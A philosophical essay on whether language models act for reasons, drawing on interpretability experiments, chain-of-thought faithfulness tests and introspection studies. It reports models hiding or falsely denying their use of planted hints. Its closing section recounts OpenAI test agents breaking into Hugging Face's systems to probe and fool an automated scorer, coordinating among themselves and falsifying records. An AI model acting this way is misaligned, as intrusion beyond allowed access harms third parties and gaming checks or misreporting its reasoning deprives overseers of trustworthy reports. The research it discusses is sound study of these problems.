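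That conclusion may be too strong, and it depends on how we use the word. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can meet Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge, though Davies denied that neural networks could. Whether they do is partly a question for experiments on their inner workings. Even if they do, a state that meets those conditions might be too isolated to give a system a reason for anything it does.

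Pete's belief about umbrellas is connected to his other beliefs. Suppose his wife tells him the umbrella has a large hole in it. He will now leave it in the stand on a wet morning and look for a hood instead, stop fetching it from the kitchen, and warn a neighbour who asks to borrow it. One new fact changes all these actions together, including some he has never performed, and he needn't think any of them through in advance. If he had learned a separate response to each situation, he would have to unlearn them one at a time.

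Even this test wouldn't distinguish Block's robot from Pete, because the robot's list would include what to do after hearing about the hole. Damaging the list might reveal the difference. If we deleted one entry, the robot would go wrong in exactly one sequence of events, whereas Pete would go wrong nearly everywhere that umbrellas matter if he forgot what they are for.

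## Do language models compute in ways that count as acting for reasons?

Researchers can suppress or replace part of a language model's internal computation while it works on a question, then see whether its answer changes in a way that makes sense. This is similar to deleting an entry from the list in Block's robot, which nobody can do because nobody can build the list.

These experiments are most relevant to Pete when the model answers immediately. Engineers now train many models to write a chain of thought before answering, which is at least superficially like rehearsing one's reasons. A model that answers immediately writes no such chain, so we have to look in its inner states for any reason it has for its answer.

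### How a model answers at once

A model such as Claude or ChatGPT completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" roughly as follows.

1. It splits the sentence into tokens and converts each token into a long list of numbers. At first, the list for "Dallas" carries no information about the words around it.
2. It updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "is" can come to carry information about Dallas. A further network then processes each list separately.
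3. After the last layer, it uses the list for the final token to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
4. A sampling procedure picks a token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the sentence. To write more, the model starts again with the longer sentence.

If the next token is "Austin", the model produced its answer in a single pass through the layers. Millière and Buckner explain that some problems require too many sequential steps for a model to solve in one pass, but it can solve them if it writes out the steps.

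Even so, a pass involves a great deal of computation. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) estimate that GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, needed about 350 trillion operations to summarise a short essay, which would take a person working 40 hours a week about 500 million years by hand. They suggest that we shouldn't simply trust intuitions about Searle's Chinese room at this scale.

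Engineers can record every number in this process, which nobody can do with a brain, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. Training starts with random settings and repeatedly adjusts them to make the correct next token more probable. Nobody decides that a certain pattern will stand for Texas. A single artificial neuron also tends to serve several apparently unrelated functions, so we can't just look for one that represents Texas.

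Millière and Buckner say that a pattern in a model represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the model uses that information. Researchers tested for both in a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a separate program could determine from the model's inner states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, which shows that the states carried the information. In later work, researchers altered the inner state for a square and the model's next move changed to fit the altered board, so the model was also using the information.

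A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Many philosophers say a state can be wrong because it has the function of tracking something, a function it may have acquired through evolution or learning. Millière and Buckner suggest a way to look for such errors. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If its inner state also indicates a plural subject, and correcting that state corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject.

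### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A model could complete the Dallas sentence correctly just because it had memorised the ending. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in 2024, reaches "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas.

The researchers first trained a substitute that approximates the model with 30 million "features". Most features are inactive at any given time, and many respond to something a person can name. They then traced how these features affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". Features for Dallas also favoured "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

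They had traced all this in the substitute, so they checked it in the original model by altering its internal states.

| What they changed | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| They suppressed the features for Dallas | Capitals of other states |
| They suppressed the features for saying a capital | Words that weren't capitals |
| They replaced the features for Texas with features for California | "Sacramento" |

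The last change is the most informative because it tests whether the meaning of the features matters. If the features for Texas led to "Austin" regardless of their meaning, as a soprano's high note breaks a glass regardless of what her words mean, there would be no reason to expect California features to lead to the capital of California.

We should be careful about generalising from this. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. They also had to make some replacements artificially strong, especially when they replaced Texas with something that wasn't an American state.

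Someone might also object that the model has just learned to associate California with Sacramento, as it has learned to follow "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Millière and Buckner discuss Nicholas Shea's distinction between transitions that depend on particular contents and those that follow a procedure whatever the contents are. The Dallas case seems to involve both. The model must have learned each capital separately, but so must a person, since nobody can work out the capital of Texas from first principles. The way the model combines a state with a request for its capital looks more general. Other models have developed a general procedure for syllogisms, although what they have learned about the world can override it when the conclusion is hard to believe, leading to mistakes similar to those people make.

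So one inner state can cause an output because of what it represents. But Davidson's account also requires a desire or some other pro attitude, and it isn't clear what attitude, if any, the model has when it writes "Austin". It may want to complete the sentence truthfully, or it may only be disposed to do so, as Quinn's radio man is disposed to turn on radios.

It is uncertain whether a model even has the relevant belief. Millière and Buckner describe an attempt to find the inner state by which a model represents a statement as true. The researchers trained a probe on a set of statements, but it did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. It had apparently learned to detect something that often accompanies truth rather than truth itself.

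Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust inner representations, but leave open whether they also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions require. They find models' behavior in games suggestive but not decisive. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more confident. They argue that models plainly answer questions, and that answering a question only makes sense as part of a whole network of beliefs and intentions. But Block's machine would also seem to answer questions, so we can't ignore what happens inside a model.

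Patrick Butlin separates agency from desire. On his view, a system can be an agent if it learns to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also acquire a coherent set of goals through learning and use them in practical reasoning. Designers specify the goals of most current systems, so Butlin's account gives little reason to think those systems have desires.

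The missing evidence would come from something like the devaluation test used on rats. Researchers would have to find a state in the model that represents an outcome, reduce the value the model assigns to that outcome, and check whether the model became less likely to bring it about in several different ways, including ways it had never used. Changing what the model represents about Texas doesn't test whether devaluing an outcome has this effect.

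### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model can start a line of verse with some idea of how the line will end, even though it writes one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

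These features also affected the words in between. When the researchers suppressed the ones for "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with something that would lead up to "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the new line ended with the corresponding word. A poem about boxes of books, for example, now had shelves "vibrant and green".

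The model's rabbit features were active at the line break but not throughout the line, much as Pete doesn't have to keep thinking about the umbrella as he crosses the hall. Altering the features elsewhere had no effect, but later tokens could still draw on what the model had computed at the line break. This resembles one of Bratman's plans, which settles a question early so that later steps can fit the answer. Iwan Williams compares representations in language models with human intentions and finds them similar in many respects but different in some important ones.

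However, Frankfurt's driver would correct his car if it drifted, and some of the altered poems failed to rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", the model wrote a line to fit "green", the word the researchers had added, without changing that word to one that rhymed. If the model chose endings in order to rhyme, the plan seems to have no longer served its purpose, a bit like when Evelyn gets smoothly onto the wrong bus.

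This comparison isn't entirely fair, since the researchers' interference with the model was unusual and forceful. A person under hypnosis might not correct herself either. A better test of guidance would leave the planned word alone and interfere with the words leading up to it, for example by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line. If the model regularly found another way to reach "rabbit", it would be compensating as Pete does when the umbrella sticks. If it also dropped "rabbit" when told that the poem no longer had to rhyme, this would suggest that it had chosen the word for the rhyme. The model may not always plan, however. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though they may have missed some.

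### One state with many uses

Evans's speaker had a single state for "John" that helped her understand ten sentences. Language models seem to have states with much more varied uses, and some of the best evidence comes from simple sums.

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two routes at once. One estimates the answer at somewhere near 92. The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. People also memorise that six plus nine is fifteen, but few estimate the total at the same time.

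The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active in some surprising places. It is active when the model reads a table of astronomical observations lasting about 39 minutes each and predicts the end time of one that started at minute 6. It is also active when the model fills in the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting 36 years from 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers substituted a feature for adding 9 and 9, the model answered 1998.

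They got a similar result across languages. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced its features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in each language. This is like Davies's evidence from correction, where one change alters many abilities at once. However, the researchers had to set the features to about four times their normal strength, which is stronger than an ordinary prompt would make them.

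So models do meet the requirement of shared inner structure, at least in these cases, but the structure is often untidy. Later research on the Othello model suggests that it represents the board through many local rules, some of which conflict. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz think findings about the internals of language models point to something that works like understanding, which they describe as seeing connections. They also stress that it is very different from human understanding because models run several mechanisms in parallel.

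Wright's comparison with the rat shows that shared structure also isn't enough for having reasons, because a state has to be available for projects other than the one that produced it. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is used more widely than we might have guessed, but in these examples only to get a digit right. We would learn more by changing how a model represents a single fact about the world and then checking whether the advice, predictions and plans that depend on that fact change too, as with the hole in Pete's umbrella.

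### Words a model is ready to say

Many philosophers think Pete must also take the clouds as a reason, and Schlosser holds that this involves being disposed to cite them. Researchers can now look in language models for something related, inner states that dispose a model to say a particular word if the occasion arises.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find these states with what they call the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a tiny change in an inner state would affect the model's final layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and average the results over a thousand prompts. In symbols, for layer ℓ they compute

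J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers for token t at that layer, and h_final,t′ is the list for the same token or a later one at the last layer. Multiplying the current list by J_ℓ, and then converting the result into tokens in the model's usual way, gives a ranking of words. The averaging matters because it picks out what a state disposes the model to say in general, and not just what it is about to say now.

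The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most of their experiments. In one, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked highly just before the model answered, and it said "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component of its inner state with a rugby component, it said "Rugby".

They then checked whether any representation of rugby would have worked as well. The part of a concept's representation that the lens picks out accounts for only 6–7% of the representation's variation. But swapping only that part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. So this small part is much more closely connected than the rest to what the model can report.

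In some results, the model seems to have thoughts that it doesn't write down. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, while the model went on copying the sentence. This is probably the closest thing in a language model to silent rehearsal.

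Pete is more like the model in another experiment. The model read a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. When the researchers asked it to predict that word, it chose an adjective, but the word "adjective" didn't appear among the lens's top results. It did appear when they asked the model which part of speech would come next. So the model could respond correctly to a feature of the passage without having the name of that feature ready to report.

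When these reportable representations were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. This fits global workspace theory, which Levy relies on. Millière and Buckner say most philosophers think that models of this kind lack a global workspace. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that their model has something that does many of the jobs of one. It works within a single pass, whereas, according to the theory, information in the brain circulates through feedback loops. *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model and notes that none of this shows whether Claude has experiences.

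The most relevant result for Schlosser comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model's behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, though they hadn't trained it to behave differently then. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared through the lens while the model worked. Removing the corresponding representations largely undid the improvement.

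Here, training a model in what it would say about its conduct changed its conduct. This is surprisingly close to what Schlosser requires when he claims that Pete takes the umbrella because he is disposed to cite the clouds. That claim seemed to get things backwards, but the training result shows that the idea isn't confused. It doesn't show that people usually work this way.

It also doesn't show that the model took honesty as a reason for anything. The lens finds single words, which don't show how honesty bears on what the model is doing. "Honest" might be part of the thought that a certain reply would be honest, the thought that it wouldn't be, or no complete thought at all. To show that a model takes a consideration as a reason, researchers would need to find a state that connects the consideration with the action it favours. If they reversed that connection, left everything else unchanged,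 and the model then avoided the action because it would be honest, they would have found something much closer to taking a consideration as a reason.

### Goals from outside

Barandiaran and Almendros think experiments like these can't show that a language model is an agent, because it doesn't meet more basic conditions. They say an agent must maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. It must have norms that come from its own activity, so that things can go well or badly for it. And it must be the source of its interactions with the world. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. A language model relies on people to maintain it, gets its standards from a training procedure, and produces output only when prompted.

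They accept that models might count as agents on a rival view, which explains the mind in terms of inferences over representations. Their example is a person who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella because she knows what umbrellas are for. They point out that, on this view, she doesn't need to see the clouds, so a model's dependence on text wouldn't by itself prevent it from making the same inference.

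Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions are for agency in general, and they don't match acting for reasons very well. The bacterium meets them, but hardly anyone thinks it swims for a reason in the way Pete takes his umbrella for one. A patient on a ventilator depends on other people to stay alive, but she can ask a nurse to open the window because the room is hot. They could reply that she has a life of her own, with habits and concerns that go beyond staying alive. That seems right, but then the important difference is that she cares about the heat, not that she maintains herself.

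Their point about norms is harder to answer. A soldier ordered to fix his bayonet can do so for a reason, because he has his own reasons for obeying, such as wanting to avoid punishment. When a model follows an instruction, it isn't clear that it has any comparable reason to obey. Training has disposed it to comply, but training also disposed the conditioned Pete to reach for an empty umbrella stand. Evidence that a model complies for some further purpose, and stops when complying no longer serves that purpose, would help show that it has such a reason. Even that might not satisfy Barandiaran and Almendros, who would ask why the further purpose was the model's own.

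### Does sampling rule out reasons?

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) defends a stronger conclusion about models and reasons as part of an argument about moral responsibility.

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does is morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must be able to take its actions as its own. It must also have intrinsic intentionality, which means that its states are about things for the agent itself, and not just because other people interpret them that way.
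3. Language models have neither ability.
4. So language models aren't morally responsible.

Keshet supports the third claim, which is the important one here, by saying that a mapping from inputs to probabilities, learned from data, fully characterises how a model operates. According to Keshet, the model's words are about things only because people interpret them that way, just as people interpret a thermometer's reading as being about the temperature. Keshet also says that picking tokens at random from the probabilities adds variety but doesn't make the process a choice, and concludes that reasons don't guide what the model writes.

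Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but we can't infer anything from this about whatever produced the probabilities. If Mona has good reasons to visit either Paris or Rome and tosses a coin to decide, the toss isn't a choice made for a reason, but she still has reasons for considering those two cities and not a third. We can also remove the randomness from a language model by always taking the most probable token, as Lindsey and colleagues did to get the line about the rabbit. It would be odd if changing this setting made the model's states more or less meaningful.

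The claim that the mapping fully characterises the model also doesn't show that the model can't act for reasons. Someone could in principle describe Pete's brain and arm in complete physical detail without mentioning umbrellas, and he would still have taken his umbrella for a reason. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. And a mapping from inputs to probabilities doesn't specify how the system computes them. Block's machine and a language model could in principle assign the same probabilities, yet replacing Texas with California would make sense only in the model.

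Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to make a related mistake, inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens because engineers first trained it to do that. This inference confuses what shaped the model with what the model came to do. It also overlooks later training for other purposes, such as giving accurate answers.

If we set probabilities aside, Keshet's case rests mainly on Searle's Chinese Room argument and on Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols could get their meaning from nothing but other symbols. These are serious challenges, but they would apply equally to a model with no randomness. Goldstein and Levinstein think the second challenge fails. Dimitri Mollo and Millière argue that later training can give a model's states the function of tracking the world, because it favours states that help produce factually accurate answers. If either reply succeeds,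 learning from text may be enough for some representation of the world, although this wouldn't show that a model's states are meaningful *for it* in Keshet's sense.

Keshet also considers the view that people are free and responsible as long as their actions respond to reasons in the right way. Keshet replies that models don't evaluate reasons, recognise them as reasons or endorse what they write. This may well show that models aren't morally responsible. But Pete didn't evaluate or endorse anything on Tuesday, and a rat that presses a lever for food may never recognise a reason as a reason. So Keshet could be right about responsibility even if some models act for reasons in a less demanding sense.

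The argument depends partly on how models behave, not only on what they are made of. Keshet says that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises, justify breaking them in another, and have no way to reconcile the two. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have desires because of the same doubt about stability. Researchers could test Keshet's claim by altering whatever a model represents about promises in one setting, then checking whether its advice, the commitments it makes and its response to having a contradiction pointed out all change together.

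## Are the reasons a language model gives the ones it acted on?

If we ask a model why it advised someone to break a promise, it will give a reason, but even a good reason may not be what led to the advice. The shopper who praised the knit of her stockings also gave a sensible answer, and nobody could tell from the answer alone whether it was true.

Whether a model's stated reason could have affected its advice depends on when the model wrote it. Suppose the model first writes "her brother lied to get her to promise", and then advises her to break the promise. Everything a model writes becomes part of the text it works from, so this sentence can affect the advice. A chain of thought written before the answer therefore resembles Mona's deliberation about Paris. If the model instead gives its advice at once and explains it only when we ask, the explanation comes too late to have affected the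 advice. It is more like what a person says afterwards about why she did something. It may be right, or the model may be confabulating, as people sometimes do. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but it had actually used a different method.

A model can write its reasons before its answer without those reasons having any effect on the answer. A person can make up her mind and then go through the motions of deliberating, and a model's answer may already be determined before it writes any reasoning. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer.

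### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the test roughly as follows.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
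3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they attributed an answer to an authority, or gave models worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These features swayed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

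In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions, since the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

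Reasoning models may still do better than other models. James Chua and Owain Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mention such influences significantly more often. Rates now vary widely among reasoning models. Young gave 12 of them 498 questions with six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9% of the time. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

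*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises Chen and colleagues' result by saying that reasoning models rarely mention the hints they use. Young's figures suggest that this is true of only some reasoning models. We should treat the exact percentages with caution, though, because when Young scored the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

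Young also searched for keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. That doesn't follow, because a word connected with the hint can appear in a chain of thought that doesn't admit to using it, and final answers are normally short and can leave the hint out without suppressing it. If Mona says she is going to Paris for the exhibition, she isn't suppressing the fact that a colleague first suggested the trip.

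*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes research in which some reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but used the hint anyway. That statement was false, whereas an explanation that omits the hint may only be incomplete.

### What an unmentioned hint leaves open

A hint can change a model's answer in more than one way. It might make the model choose C directly, so that the reasoning it writes plays no part in the choice. Or it might lead the model to look for points in favour of C, which then lead it to choose C. In the second case, the stated reasons contributed to the choice even though the model never mentioned the professor. The position of the stockings would have worked the same way if it made the last pair seem softer.

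But a professor's opinion, unlike a pair's position, is a sensible reason for a choice. The model may have relied on that opinion without saying so. The hint test can't show whether it did, so some researchers edit the model's reasoning instead.

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. If a model gives the same answer however badly we damage its reasoning, it probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. How much the damage changed the models' answers varied considerably from task to task.

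Zaman and Srivastava tried the cruder edit of replacing a model's chain of thought with three dots. They first ran the hint test on three small models, and it counted at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. Replacing those chains of thought changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many of their experiments, and 60% of the time in one. They also retrained the models to unlearn individual steps of the reasoning, then asked for an answer without a chain of thought. For one model, at least half of the chains of thought they could test contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

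So an unmentioned hint doesn't show that the reasons a model did mention were idle. But the dots show only that the text mattered, not that its meaning did. A better experiment swaps one real chain of thought for another. Let p(q, r) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it sees question q followed by reasoning r. Zaman and Srivastava compare two averages:

- direct effect = average of p(q with hint, r) − p(q, r)
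- indirect effect = average of p(q, r written after the hint) − p(q, r)

Here r is the reasoning the model writes when there is no hint. The direct effect is what the hint does while the reasoning stays the same. Measuring the indirect effect means removing the hint and keeping only the reasoning it led the model to write. This is like giving Mona's notes on Paris to someone who doesn't know about her colleague's suggestion and seeing whether they persuade him too.

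When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models, even though their reasoning didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was usually larger when a line of formatting code gave away the answer, as was the indirect effect when small black squares marked the hinted answer. The same model may therefore rationalise given one hint and reason its way to an answer given another.

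Even this experiment doesn't show that the model acted on the reasons in the text. A chain of thought may state its conclusion, and the model could be copying that. We would learn more by changing a reason and keeping the stated conclusion. For example, if the question asked for a mammal and the reasoning said that C was the only mammal on the list, we could change "mammal" to "reptile" in the reasoning and see whether the model still chose C.

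Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models often leave hints out because an explanation has to compress what produced the answer. Their evidence comes from having models write many chains of thought for each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the professor was about 90%. But the result would be about the same if each chain of thought had an independent 13% chance of mentioning him, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. At that rate, someone who read only one chain of thought would usually see no mention of the hint.

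The study's AI judge was poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings didn't change.

### Can a model report its own states?

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices with theories that any observer could apply. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has information about itself that a well-informed observer would lack. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, and these models predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed as well.

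In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic choices, without including any description of it. The models could then describe what they had learned to do. One that had learned to write insecure code described its code as insecure. This is a kind of self-knowledge, but of a disposition rather than of the reason for a particular act. Alvarez's Fred may know that he is generous without having told us what he saw in favour of giving to this charity.

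Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, altered models' inner states directly and asked the models what they noticed. In one example, he recorded Claude Opus 4.1's inner state as it read text in capital letters and subtracted its state as it read a control text. He then added the difference to the model's inner state while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The model said it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting.

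Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but succeeded only about 20% of the time, even at the most effective injection strength and layer. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the standard models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still well below the 20% success rate.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model mustn't have worked out its state by reading its own earlier words. Claude Opus 4.1 seems to meet this third condition, because it hadn't yet written anything about shouting when it said it noticed something. Finally, the model must represent that it is in the state. If someone stimulated a model to say "love", it might write "I am thinking about love" without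 having noticed anything about itself. To make this less likely, Lindsey asked the model whether there was an injected thought at all, not just what it was thinking about. He acknowledges that this gives only indirect evidence for the last condition.

Even a successful report may be partly confabulated. Claude Opus 4.1 described the thought about shouting as "overly intense", but the experiment doesn't show that this was true. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up by Macar, Yang and colleagues, again found no false alarms, this time with a variety of prompts. It traces the ability to detect injected thoughts largely to the later training that turns a model into an assistant. It also reports that detection was about 50% better when researchers suppressed the models' tendency to refuse requests. So the low success rate may partly reflect how companies train models to talk about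 themselves.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a conversation as if Claude Opus 4.1 had written it. When asked, the model said the word was an accident. But when he injected a representation of bread into the model's inner states before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. Unlike the people shown swapped photographs, who had lost track of their choice, the model seems to have checked the word against its earlier states, and altering those states was enough to mislead it.

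A model may be able to tell whether it meant to write "bread" without being able to say why. To test whether it can report its reasons, researchers could give it two good reasons for a choice, as Amelie had two friends in Chicago. They could then alter its inner states so that only one reason affected the choice, and ask which one it had acted on. If the model named that reason more reliably than an outside observer could guess it, it would be doing something that people may not always manage.

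### What were OpenAI's agents after?

Sometimes investigators have to infer a system's reasons from records of what it did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An automated scorer was to mark the exercises, many of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI first reported that the agents had been trying to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then examined the records with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

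The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. That was far too much to read, so they used AI to analyse it. For 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, the AI labelled every motive it could find. An agent could have several, and these were among the most common:

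| Apparent motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining resources that agents could share | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer's lead in these numbers is small. When the AI had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. Even this division is unclear, because an agent might want the records of other attempts to learn how the scorer had treated them.

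Better evidence for METR's judgement is that the agents had found a way to produce the answers before the attack began. They didn't think the answers were enough, because they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they hadn't reached in the intended way. Many were also confident that their exercises had no proper solution, so they wouldn't have expected to find one to steal. The agents were therefore probably looking for something other than answers or solutions.

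The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't set it up to check how they got their answers, so they could have passed by submitting what they had. Like Othello, they acted on something that wasn't true, and we can't make sense of what they did without mentioning what they believed.

Helping others is harder to rule out as a motive than the table suggests. Most agents shared their discoveries when this didn't help with their own exercises, and some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest. This is evidence against the idea that each agent cared only about its own score, though it is compatible with an interest in the scorer, since learning to fool it would have helped them all. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's investigation didn't cover how their behaviour arose in training. Some agents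 may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Other agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

METR had no time to check the labels carefully. The AI that produced them tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and a few of the agents were copies of the same model. About 7% of the records also contained small falsifications the agents had made while testing ways to fool the scorer. However, the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their chains of thought, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read them. This gives some reason to trust their chains of thought, though the agents could still have left out an influence, as models do in the hint tests. Investigators may have weaker evidence in future. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged in September that the written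 reasoning of the company's newest model had become less reliable to monitor.

We could test METR's judgement the way we tested Pete. In a sealed simulation, researchers could tell similar agents from the start that the scorer looks only at the answer. If the agents submitted the answers they had and didn't try to break in anywhere, this would suggest that the original agents attacked to get past the scorer. If they attacked anyway, some other motive must have been enough to make them do it. METR couldn't try this with the model behind most of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.
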